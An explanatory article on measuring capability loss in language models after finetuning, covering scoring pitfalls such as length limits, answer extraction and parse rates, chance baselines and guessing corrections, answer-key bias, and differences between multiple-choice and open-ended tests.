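# Detecting capability loss after finetuning: benchmark design, chance baselines and parse-rate checks

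## What is capability loss, and how does a test turn answers into a score?

Capability loss is a drop in how well a language model can do a task, under reasonable prompting, after further training for another purpose. This further training, called finetuning, adjusts a finished model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) using a comparatively small set of new examples, such as legal questions or refusals of dangerous requests. The model uses the same parameters for other tasks, so a change that improves its legal answers can worsen its arithmetic or French. Researchers have known about this effect in neural networks since the 1980s, mostly under the name "catastrophic forgetting". To detect it, they compare the model immediately before the finetuning under study (the before model) with the model immediately after it (the after model).

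Supervised finetuning (or instruction finetuning) trains the model on prompts with finished answers, raising the probability it assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in those answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Its most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), measures both probabilities against a frozen copy of the starting model, which discourages the new model from drifting far. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Any of these methods can use low-rank adapters (LoRA), which keep the original parameters fixed and train only small added matrices.

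One reason to compare scores before and after finetuning is to catch side effects. In a routine example, *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write FORM, a computer-algebra language, using an adapter amounting to 0.5% of the parameters. Afterwards, the model's score fell from 76.5% to 73.9% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions; from 92.0% to 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems; and from 63.4% to 62.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The paper concludes that the adapter effectively prevents forgetting. The programming loss is one task out of 164 and the maths loss is three problems out of 200, so either could be luck. But the MMLU loss is some 240 questions out of 9,183, which is unlikely to be luck.

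Safety researchers who make a model more honest or less willing to help with weapons usually also claim that the intervention did not reduce its capability, which they need a test to support. They also need to rule out damage as the cause of the effect they are studying. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), which reports that training models against their own beliefs can make them misaligned, includes a capability check because "a damaged model can read as misaligned on any evaluation". The results were mixed. MMLU scores stayed within about one point of the starting model's, but scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, were five to eight points below those of a control model that had learned true statements.

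### From one question to a score

A café uses 30 eggs a day and buys them in boxes of 12. How many boxes does it need for six days? The answer to this GSM8K-style question is 15. Getting from the question to a benchmark score takes six steps, and each can introduce an error unrelated to arithmetic. Many of the measurements below come from Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a self-published book whose experiments change one step at a time. Most are single runs on one or two models, so they show how large such errors can get but not how large they usually are.

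The evaluation software first builds the prompt. It adds instructions, perhaps a few worked examples, and the chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A template that differs from the one used in the model's training can lower the score by itself. Choices that look harmless, such as the order of the worked examples, can lower it too. Verma put the same five examples in five orders, and one model's accuracy on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Both models must get the same prompt, but that may not be enough, because *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023) found that the formats that suit one model only weakly predict those that suit another. If finetuning changes which format suits the model, a fixed prompt favours either the original or the finetuned version. *How Output Format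 Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a single evaluation setting can decide whether finetuning looks like a gain or a loss.

The model then generates its answer. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probability, a second run can give a different answer. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes that source of variation, but scores can still differ between the programs used to run the model. Verma cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy spanned 16.6 points across five such programs. If the before and after models are tested on different programs, the difference in their scores may come from the programs rather than the finetuning. Some multiple-choice tests don't generate text and instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the option letters.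 These tests can give a wrong score if they look up the probabilities at the wrong position in the text. In Verma's run, that mistake produced 21.1% on MMLU for a model that scored between 75% and 77% under three compatible set-ups.

The length limit, the largest number of tokens allowed per answer, can stop the model before it reaches "15". With a limit of eight tokens, Verma measured an accuracy of 0.08% on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The same model reached 51.55% with 256 tokens, although the limit still cut off 59.2% of the answers, and 93.18% with 1,024. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that models that write out long reasoning before they answer are the most at risk, because a model cut off before it finishes reasoning scores zero without having given a wrong answer. If finetuning makes answers longer, a limit that was ample for the original model can therefore make the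 finetuned model appear to have lost capability when it hasn't.

Suppose the model finishes and writes, "30 × 6 = 180 eggs, and 180 / 12 = 15 boxes." A program then has to extract the answer. A rule that takes the last number returns 15. A rule that accepts only a number after a special marker returns nothing, and a loose rule that takes a number after an equals sign may return 180. Verma applied three rules of roughly these kinds to one fixed set of outputs and obtained 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%. The parse rate is the share of outputs from which the program can extract an answer. Many scoring programs mark the rest, called unparsed outputs, as wrong, even when a human reader would immediately find the right answer.

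Grading compares the extracted answer with the answer key. A strict text comparison scores "15", "15.0" and "fifteen" differently, although they should receive the same score. Some evaluators use a second language model as the grader, which handles variation in wording better but also makes mistakes. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) compared the approaches with human judgement. On MMLU, pattern matching ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B, while the human graders and the language-model grader both ranked Qwen-3-32B higher.

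The last step is to compute the accuracy, which is the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. Interpreting it requires knowing the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing. With k equally likely options, the chance level is 1/k, so it is 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question. The before model's score minus the chance level is the headroom, the largest drop the benchmark can show. On MMLU, the FORM study's starting model had 76.5 − 25 = 51.5 points of headroom. The egg question has no options, and a blind guess is almost never right, so nearly all of the before model's score on such questions is headroom.

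### Four outcomes for each question

An average also discards the information about which questions went wrong. Both models answer the same questions, so each question has one of four outcomes. Here is an invented test of 100 questions:

| | After model right | After model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before model right | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Before model wrong | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Total | 66 | 34 | 100 |

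Suppose a model's score on a 100-question test drops from 70% to 66% after finetuning. Twelve questions went from right to wrong (loss flips), and eight went from wrong to right (gain flips). *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) calculates the change in score as Δ = 100(G − L)/N, where G is the number of gain flips, L the number of loss flips and N the number of questions. Here, Δ = 100 × (8 − 12)/100 = −4 points. The paper also uses the share of previously right answers that the model lost, which here is 12 out of 70, or 17%.

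Four loss flips and no gain flips would have given the same four-point drop. That would be somewhat better evidence of damage, since every change would be a loss, though four questions are very few. Twelve loss flips and eight gain flips look more like the result of a model guessing at many questions and guessing differently the second time.

A flip is a change in the scored outcome, and it can happen without finetuning. When Verma raised the length limit for the same model from 256 to 1,024 tokens on 512 questions, 197 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong. Raising the limit further, to 4,096, changed only seven of 1,319 final answers, one of them from right to wrong. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* cautions that lost answers do not by themselves show that the underlying knowledge is gone.

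### Lost skill, worse instruction following, changed defaults

Even when the scoring is sound, a changed response to the egg question can mean different things. If the after model answers "180 boxes", it has lost some arithmetic ability, or at least failed to use it. If the prompt asked for the working and the model writes only "15", its arithmetic is intact but its instruction following is worse. If the prompt didn't ask for the working, and the after model writes only "15" where the before model wrote a paragraph, its default has changed, and some users will prefer the new one.

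Finetuning can improve one capability while weakening another. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), supervised finetuning raised the share of correct maths answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, while the score for obeying constraints attached to the same problems, such as writing only in lowercase, fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. A habit learned in finetuning can also affect how well a model follows instructions. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, finetuned a small model on biomedical facts with training answers of about 30 tokens. Asked for an all-lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, the model wrote 155 words in lowercase before finetuning and a single eight-word sentence beginning with a capital letter afterwards. It had learned from the training data to answer briefly, and it also broke the lowercase instruction.

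In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) built a set of 14,541 test questions around this separation and sorted what they measure into three groups. CAN covers what a model can do if prompted ideally, including knowledge, reasoning and robustness to a change of wording or language. WILL covers the model's defaults for whether it answers, how much information it gives and at what length. HOW covers execution, such as following instructions and producing a required output format. When a multiple-choice answer does not have the expected form, a second language model checks it against the answer key, so that bad formatting is not counted as missing knowledge. Separate tests measure the parse rate.

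Thede and colleagues took seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, and finetuned them on legal or medical material mixed with general data. One arm used 60,000 instruction examples and another 126,000 preference pairs. The results after instruction finetuning on the legal mixture, as relative changes averaged within each family, differ a good deal by group:

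| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills (CAN) | −4.3% | −11.3% | stable |
| Instruction following (HOW) | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Length of answers (WILL) | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

Gemma lost more knowledge and skill than instruction following, while Llama lost more instruction following. The largest figures are for answer length, but it is debatable whether those changes are losses. Thede and colleagues note that short, standardised answers may be an advantage in some fields. They also report that many models whose defaults drifted strongly stayed stable on CAN.

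Their main finding is that instruction finetuning did more damage than direct preference optimisation (DPO). In the main runs, DPO had a learning rate one fifth as high and a different mixture of data, which could explain the difference, so they repeated the comparison with the amount of data, share of legal material, learning rate and batch size all matched. Scores still fell by 12.66% on average after instruction finetuning, against roughly 2.4% to 2.7% after DPO. In the main runs, DPO also improved scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by more than instruction finetuning did in five of the seven models, so its smaller losses don't seem to be the result of teaching the models less.

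The 12.66%, however, is a relative change, so a score of 80 would fall to about 70 and a score of 40 to about 35. If two models lose the same number of points, the one that started higher looks more stable. The figure also averages shorter answers together with wrong ones. It is fairly convincing as a ranking of the two methods, but it is not an estimate of how much capability the models lost.

Reinforcement learning seems closer to DPO in how much forgetting it causes. In a smaller trial on three mid-sized models, Thede and colleagues found an average decline of about 4%, with larger drops in instruction following and output format for Llama. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better than supervised finetuning at similar performance on the new task, and that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities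 on that task have moved. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own outputs. That cannot explain DPO's results, because DPO learns from fixed pairs; its frozen reference copy probably limits forgetting instead. In the *CapTrack* experiments, smaller adapters forgot less but also learned less of the legal material, a less favourable trade-off than the FORM study suggests.

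Thede and colleagues define CAN in terms of ideal prompting, but they test every model with the same fixed prompts and don't search for better ones. A drop on CAN therefore means that the model did worse under those prompts. The drop may include suppression, the apparent loss of an ability that would return with a different prompt or a little more training.

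## How does guessing limit the drop that a benchmark can show?

A model that has forgotten everything will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If a model scores 30% on such a test before finetuning, forgetting can therefore lower its score by only about 5 percentage points, compared with about 60 for a model that starts at 85%.

### The know-or-guess model

The simplest assumption is that a model either knows an answer and gets the question right, or knows nothing about it and picks one of the k options at random. If t is the share of questions to which it knows the answer, it gets all of those right and one in k of the rest:

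accuracy = t + (1 − t)/k

Solving for t gives the known share behind an observed score:

t = (k × accuracy − 1)/(k − 1)

Suppose that finetuning makes a model forget the answers to a fraction d of all the questions, each of which has k options. The finetuned model guesses on these and still gets one in k right, so its accuracy drops by d − d/k, or d(k − 1)/k. The measured drop is therefore half of the true loss with two options, three quarters with four, and nine tenths with ten.

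Before finetuning, a model might score 30% on one four-option benchmark and 85% on another. For the 30% score, t = (1.2 − 1)/3, so the model can answer about 6.7% of the questions without guessing. If finetuning removed that ability entirely, the score would drop by only 5 points. For the 85% score, t = (3.4 − 1)/3 = 80%, and losing the ability entirely would lower the score by 60 points.

Luck also affects both scores. Suppose each benchmark has 200 questions and the two models' results are independent. For the 30% benchmark, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a gap that luck alone produces) is √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.25 × 0.75/200), or about 4.5 points. Evaluators usually want a drop of about two standard errors before they rule out luck, so this benchmark could not reliably detect even a total loss of knowledge, which would lower the score by only 5 points. Detecting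 that loss 80% of the time would take about 1,250 questions. On the 85% benchmark, a total loss would lower the score by about 15 standard errors.

In the FORM study, the model's MMLU score fell from 76.5% to 73.9% after finetuning. For the share of questions the model could answer without guessing, the formula gives an estimated drop from 68.7% to 65.2%. That is a loss of 3.5 points, or about 5% of the original share.

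*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) applies this correction to its four-option questions. Some exams apply it by deducting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer, a rule that *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tried on 31 language models. If a model answers every question, its average mark under that rule equals t. But the correction doesn't make a test more sensitive, because it increases the noise by the same factor as the drop. On the 30% benchmark, the 5-point drop becomes 6.7 points and the standard error rises from 4.5 to 5.9.

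*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tests the assumption that models either know an answer or guess. Under this assumption, agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question can help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it cannot separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. This puts an upper limit on how well agreement can identify right answers. All 16 combinations of model and benchmark stayed within that limit, which is weak support for the assumption because a measurement can stay below an upper limit for many other reasons.

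*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the assumption is too simple. The study analysed the probabilities that 189 models gave to each option in 31,554 questions. Ranking the models by ability estimated from wrong responses alone gave a correlation of 0.943 with the ranking from all responses. Purely random guesses could not have carried that information about ability. Weaker and stronger models evidently prefer different wrong options, in part because they know something about the questions they get wrong.

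t is a useful summary of how far a score lies above guessing, but it doesn't count the facts a model knows, because a model can have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two wrong options out of four on every question, and then guesses, scores 50% on average. By the formula, it knows a third of the answers, although it knows none of them outright. Similarly, if a model knew an answer before finetuning and can only narrow it down to two options afterward, its expected score on that question drops by 50 points, instead of the 75 points it would lose if it had to guess among all four.

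### Letter habits and uneven answer keys

A guesser that picks uniformly at random among k options averages 1/k even if the answer key favours one letter, as Yauney and Mimno prove in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024). But a model that doesn't know the answer rarely spreads its choices evenly. *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024) found that, in one of the test formats tried, the early language model GPT-2 was almost always right when the answer was A and almost always wrong otherwise.

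A model that favors one letter can beat chance if that letter is the right answer more often than the others. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a 200-question benchmark built around a chemistry simulator, A is right 63 times, so a model that always answers A scores 31.5%. For models that vary their answers, Ovcharov's *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) estimates the score that letter preferences alone would produce. It multiplies the share of times a model picks each letter by the share of questions for which that letter is right, then adds up the products. The study gave models the answer options from 8,128 questions in a Ukrainian exam for judges, without the questions themselves. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, apparently better than chance, but it chose A 92% of the time, and its letter preferences alone would have produced a score of 28.7%.

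Finetuning can change how a model guesses. Suppose the model has to guess at half the questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* both before and after finetuning, but it spreads its guesses evenly before and always guesses A after. Its score rises by about three points even though it has learned nothing, which is enough to hide a real loss of that size.

An answer key that contains more of one answer than another can also make a useless test look reassuring. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, compressed a small model by restricting most of its parameters to three possible values per layer. The before-and-after comparison works the same way for compression as for finetuning. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the original and compressed models both scored 62.7%. Always giving the more common answer also scores 62.7%, so the original had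 no margin above that baseline to lose, and the equal scores don't show that compression preserved its ability.

Retention percentages understate the loss when they divide one raw score by another, because both scores include points that guessing would earn. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive, the compressed model scored 59.3% and the original 88.0%, which Malik and colleagues report as 67% retention. Giving every review the same answer scores 51.7%. The original scored 36.3 points above that baseline and the compressed model 7.6, so the compressed model kept about 21% of the original's margin.

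Evaluators can find the best constant answer from the answer key alone. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) calculates it twice, once from the test's own key and once from a separate set of questions. The first is the stricter comparison because it uses information that no honest guesser would have. Malik and colleagues also require balanced accuracy to exceed chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on questions where the right answer is A, the accuracy on those where it is B, and so on, so a constant answer scores exactly 1/k with k answer options.

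Benchmark designers can prevent much of this problem by balancing the answer key, as in *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark on antibody targets. They also need to calculate the chance level separately if questions differ in their number of options or marks. For a set of Vietnamese school exams, *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) gives chance levels from 19.75% of the marks in mathematics to 27.25% in five other subjects.

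### Clues in the options

Balancing the answer letters doesn't help if the wording of the options gives the answer away. With the questions hidden, GPT-5.6 chose the right option for 51.5% of the judges' exam items, even though Ovcharov had already removed those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone. With the questions visible, GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% on a sample of 400. That leaves about 44 points of headroom above its score with the questions hidden, compared with about 71 points above the 25% expected from random guessing.

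Whether 51.5% is the right floor depends on what finetuning might damage. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The right answer is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A model needs some legal knowledge to notice that "various" is not the law's wording. GPT-5.6's score could fall well below 51.5% if finetuning destroyed that knowledge, but 51.5% would be about the lowest possible score if finetuning only damaged the model's ability to read and apply the question.

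The distinction is easier to draw for questions about videos, where the missing ability is seeing the video. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on six video benchmarks with and without the videos. They also tried five simple rules that need no model, such as choosing the longest option, and kept the best rule for each benchmark. The last column below gives the share of the headroom above chance that remained without the video.

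| Benchmark | Chance | Best simple rule | No video | With video | Headroom kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0% | 23.0% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 30% |
| EgoSchema | 20.0% | 29.7% | 47.6% | 80.6% | 46% |
| LVBench | 25.0% | 29.2% | 40.4% | 84.1% | 26% |
| QBench-Video | 37.3% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Perception Test | 31.6% | 35.7% | 37.8% | 82.6% | 12% |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25% |

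Without the video, the model kept on average 29% of its headroom, the margin by which its score exceeds chance. If finetuning left it unable to see at all, its EgoSchema score would fall by about 33 points, even though that score is 61 points above chance. Perception Test is much better suited to detecting such damage, because 45 of its 51 points of headroom depend on the video.

When Piercy and colleagues showed the video but hid the question and options, scores fell to roughly chance, so the advantage came from the text. They could not tell how much of it reflected general knowledge, badly written options or memorised questions, and they ran this test on only one model. Anyone using these benchmarks to check for capability loss should repeat the test on their own model before finetuning, since Ovcharov found that stronger models extract more from the options.

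One way to lower the guessing floor is to ask each question several times in altered forms and count it as right only if every answer is right. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a random guesser facing five options would get ten out of ten right about once in ten million attempts. But this works only if the guesses are independent, and they aren't if a clue in the wording helps every time. On the judges' exam, Haiku chose the right option in all eight attempts for 11.8% of the items, without seeing the questions and with the options in random order each time. Random guessing would do that for about one item in 65,000.

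### The best of several guessers

Even when guessing averages 25%, a single guesser can score higher by luck. On 100 four-option questions, random scores have a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points. Someone who tries ten prompts and reports only the highest score will tend to report a lucky one.

Yauney and Mimno calculate how lucky. Let F(x) be the probability that one random guesser gets at most x of n questions right. The best of m independent guessers gets at most x right only if all of them do, which has probability F(x)^m. The average accuracy of the best guesser is therefore:

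(1/n) × the sum over x from 0 to n of x × [F(x)^m − F(x − 1)^m]

With pure guessing, the best of ten runs on 100 four-option questions would score about 32%. If a model's best of ten runs before finetuning is also 32%, that score is no evidence that it has room to fall.

The problem is common on small tests. Yauney and Mimno ran six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks of at most 200 questions. For each combination, they tried up to 200 choices of worked examples and kept the best score. Of the 255 best scores that beat ordinary chance, 56 (22%) did not beat the best score expected from the same number of random guessers.

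A before-and-after comparison can be biased if the two models are treated differently. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on the before model and then tests the after model once on the best of them, only the before model's score is inflated by picking the luckiest result. Two models that only guess would show an average drop of about seven points. A loss can also be hidden if a developer saves ten versions of the after model during training and reports the one with the best benchmark score. The real bias should be smaller, because one model's answers under different prompts are usually more alike than those of independent guessers. It is safest to choose prompts and versions using questions that are not part of the final comparison.

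### Why a near-perfect score is also a problem

When finetuning destroys a capability completely, headroom is largest if the model scored 100% beforehand, as the know-or-guess model predicts. But a test with near-perfect scores can be as insensitive to moderate damage as one with scores near chance, because knowledge is not all or nothing.

Suppose a model gives the right answer odds of 99 to 1 on an easy question and 3 to 1 on a harder one. If finetuning divides both odds by four, the probability of the right answer drops from 99% to 96% on the easy question and from 75% to 43% on the harder one. If the software always takes the most probable option, the score on the easy question doesn't change.

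In test theory, the usual way to model this is to let the chance of knowing an answer rise smoothly with ability and to add guessing on top. For four-option questions that are all equally hard for the model, the formula gives the following relative numbers of questions needed to detect the same small loss of ability:

| Before score | 30% | 40% | 50% | 68% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
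| Questions needed | 15 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 16 |

A test is most sensitive to capability loss when the model scores 68% before finetuning. At 30% or 99%, it needs about 15 times as many questions to be equally sensitive. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 76 of 77 questions correctly (98.7%) on an official law school admission test. That test could reveal a collapse in GPT-5's reasoning but probably not a modest decline.

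Errors in the answer key can put a benchmark's ceiling below 100%. Piercy and colleagues had people recheck the questions in LVBench, one of the six video benchmarks, and the correct answer changed on 313 (20.5%) of the 1,530 answerable questions. Most of these changes only rewrote the text of the answer, but in 94 cases, or about 6% of the answerable questions, the correct answer moved to a different existing option. A perfect model would get those questions wrong under the old key, so it would score around 94%. A model that scores in the low nineties on such a test before finetuning may already be close to the ceiling.

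### How to read scores below chance

A score below chance gives a negative t, even though a model's knowledge can't be less than zero. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which rescales agreement scores so that chance is zero, treats negative values as systematic disagreement. But an evaluator should rule out luck before looking for a systematic cause, because a model that guesses on 100 four-option questions will score 20% or less fairly often.

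If a score is too far below chance to be bad luck, the scoring program may have failed to read the answers. QBench-Video's official scorer gave the no-video model 17.3%, while a more tolerant scorer gave it 50.8%. A model that habitually picks one letter can also score below chance if the answer key doesn't favour that letter. The compressed model in Malik and colleagues' study answered A to 98.6% of MMLU questions and scored 23.0%. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) recommends comparing accuracy across the letters of the correct answers, which exposes such habits. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, one Claude Sonnet model was right on 68.8% of the questions whose answer was C but only 12.8% of those whose answer was B.

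The questions themselves can also push a score below chance. After Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku could often answer from the options alone, Haiku scored 20.4% on the rest, because the filter had kept the items where Haiku preferred a wrong option. Rewriting the wrong options instead lowered the score without the question to 16.8%. A model could exploit this pattern too, by avoiding the option that looks most plausible.

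Any part of a drop that falls below chance needs a separate explanation. If a model falls from 45% to 15% on a four-option test, lost knowledge can account for at most 20 of the 30 points, because guessing would still score about 25%. A starting score below chance is also misleading. On CB, a small test of whether one statement follows from another, Malik and colleagues' original model scored 8.9% and the compressed one 48.2%, a "retention" of 540%. Giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%, so neither score is good evidence of ability.

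### Choosing questions of the right difficulty

A four-option test works well if the model scores between about 50% and 90% on it before finetuning. Within that range, the test needs less than twice as many questions as it would at the best starting score. Open-ended questions, which a model can rarely answer correctly by guessing, are most sensitive when the starting score is 50%.

The before model's average score can be misleading. If the model finds half of a set of four-option questions trivial and guesses on the rest, it scores about 62.5%, which looks ideal, but moderate damage will lower its accuracy on few of the questions. Running the before model several times on each question, with the options shuffled, shows which questions it usually but not always gets right.

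Evaluators who keep only the questions that the model got right before finetuning should select them with one set of runs and measure the before score with another. If the same run is used for both, the before score is 100% by construction, and some of those right answers were lucky guesses. For the model that scored 30%, fewer than a quarter of its right answers came from knowledge. If it guessed afresh on a second run, it would score about 42% on the selected questions, a drop of 58 points with no finetuning.

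One objection is that harder questions matter more, because developers may care most about a model's most advanced abilities, and those may decline first. A test on which the model scored 85% before finetuning could miss that decline.

In Malik and colleagues' study, the compressed model kept between 55% and 64% of the original's headroom on three tests of reading and everyday reasoning. It did much worse on MMLU, which tests specialist knowledge. A probe (a simple classifier trained to find the right answer from the model's internal activity) answered 43.8% of MMLU questions correctly for the original model and 26.2% for the compressed one, barely above chance. An evaluator who looked only at the easier tests would have badly underestimated the loss.

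Choosing hard material did not guarantee that a test would show the damage. When Malik and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of each answer's text, the original model got 27.0% and the compressed model 27.3%, a retention of 101%. The original was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so its score had little room to fall. When the models answered with letters, the original scored 44.7% and the compressed model 23.0%, which did show a collapse. The compressed model nearly always answered A, so its letter score alone could not establish that it had lost the knowledge, but the probe suggests that it had.

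Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give another reason to distrust a near-chance score measured before finetuning. When they finetuned older models on multiple-choice questions, many that had scored at chance on MMLU gained ten points or more. Those models probably already had relevant knowledge that the test could not measure until they learned the format. Finetuning that happens to teach the format could therefore raise a model's score even as the model loses other knowledge.

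If hard questions matter, evaluators should change the test so that it can show a larger drop. They can offer ten options per question instead of four. A score of 30% before finetuning then means that the model knows about 22% of the answers, and losing them all would lower the score by 20 points, or about five standard errors with 200 questions. Open-ended questions with the same starting score would allow an even larger drop. Evaluators can also keep the four options and use only the hard questions that the model reliably gets right before finetuning. If there are none, the model has no measurable ability on that material to begin with, so the test cannot show whether finetuning took any away.

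## Do multiple-choice and open-ended questions show the same losses?

Scores on open-ended questions have more room to fall than scores on multiple-choice questions, but the two formats also test different things. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions. Its score on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended general-knowledge questions, fell from 65% to 44%, while its MMLU score rose slightly. The finetuning did harm the model, although MMLU did not show it, but the model had not lost a third of its general knowledge, even though its TriviaQA score fell by about that much.

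### What each format asks for

A benchmark can test in several ways whether a model knows that the band Oasis played its first gig at a club called the Boardwalk. A multiple-choice question can name the club and list four bands, and the model answers with a letter. The model has to recognise the right name or rule out the other three. A probability-ranking test uses the same list, but the software takes the name to which the model assigns the highest probability. A short-answer question names only the club, and the model has to produce "Oasis". Other questions need long reasoning, such as a maths problem with 20 steps, where the model must also carry each result correctly into the next step.

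In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often models store facts that they can't produce. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The rule for recall was demanding, since a model had to answer four questions about the fact, each correctly in more than half of its attempts.

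Multiple-choice and open-ended results differed most clearly when the question reversed the order of the source text. In an article on Oasis, the band appears before the club, so "Where did Oasis play its first gig?" follows the text and "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" reverses it. On open-ended questions, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the text and 74% when the order was reversed. In multiple choice, all 13 models in the study found reversed questions about as easy as questions that followed the text, or easier.

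When reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not state directly. A short-answer score therefore depends partly on whether the model reasons first. If finetuning teaches the model to answer immediately, its score can drop even if it has lost no facts.

In calculations, the options also help a model catch its own mistakes, a check that open-ended questions don't provide. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that models typically work out a problem first and then look for their result among the options. If it isn't there, they try again or go through the options one by one.

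Small losses also add up over a long solution. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step solution right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and it never corrects them. It will get 82% of its solutions right. If finetuning lowers the per-step rate to 97%, the model will get 54% right. This may partly explain why a model can get worse at long mathematics problems while its MMLU score stays the same.

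Chandak and colleagues compared the formats question by question on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems that exists in both versions. They measured agreement with Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

π is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Correcting for chance matters because a useless grader can still have high raw agreement. If 70% of a model's answers are right, a grader that marks every answer correct agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is −0.18.

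Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results agreed only weakly with the true grades of its open-ended answers (π = 0.26). In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the question right with options and wrong without them. When the options were ranked by probability, the results were almost unrelated to the open-ended grades (π = 0.07). When the model judged each option separately, its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% on open-ended questions, but π was still only 0.43. A model can therefore have nearly the same average accuracy in two formats while getting different questions right in each.

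### A drop in trivia that MMLU missed

Chen and colleagues used low-rank adapters to finetune three models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions. Each training answer contained the correct option and an explanation. The table shows scores before and after finetuning. PopQA is another set of open-ended factual questions. Under exact match, an answer counts as correct only if its text is the same as a listed answer, ignoring details such as capitalization.

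| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 58.14 → 59.43 | 56.18 → 61.27 | 51.54 → 55.75 |
| MMLU, medical | 71.54 → 72.20 | 76.45 → 76.04 | 68.87 → 67.97 |
| MMLU, other | 64.82 → 65.51 | 73.26 → 73.75 | 66.74 → 67.45 |
| TruthfulQA (MC2) | 44.17 → 42.65 | 64.75 → 49.03 | 58.74 → 45.89 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 65.03 → 43.95 | 32.96 → 23.27 | 30.57 → 1.04 |
| TriviaQA, F1 | 71.04 → 56.59 | 43.06 → 31.41 | 39.10 → 13.58 |
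| PopQA, exact match | 19.30 → 11.60 | 5.51 → 4.95 | 2.97 → 1.45 |

All the MMLU scores moved by less than a point. But MMLU and TriviaQA cover different facts, and finetuning could have left the ones in MMLU intact. Chen and colleagues therefore tested the same TriviaQA facts as both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Exact match fell from 63.1 to 43.8, while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The model also ranked the first token of the right answer above all other possible next tokens almost as often after finetuning as before.

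They then sorted 300 TriviaQA answers that exact match had scored as right before finetuning and wrong after it. In 77.3% of them, the format or length was the problem. In one example, the model began with the right word and then added an explanation, like the answers it was trained on. The rest were wrong names, valid answers that exact match rejected, and non-answers. A separate language model agreed with 97.3% of these labels.

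When Chen and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, the finetuned model correctly answered 270 (90.0%) of the 300 questions it had failed. Only 232 of those failures were due to format or length, so the model must also have correctly answered at least 38 of the other 68.

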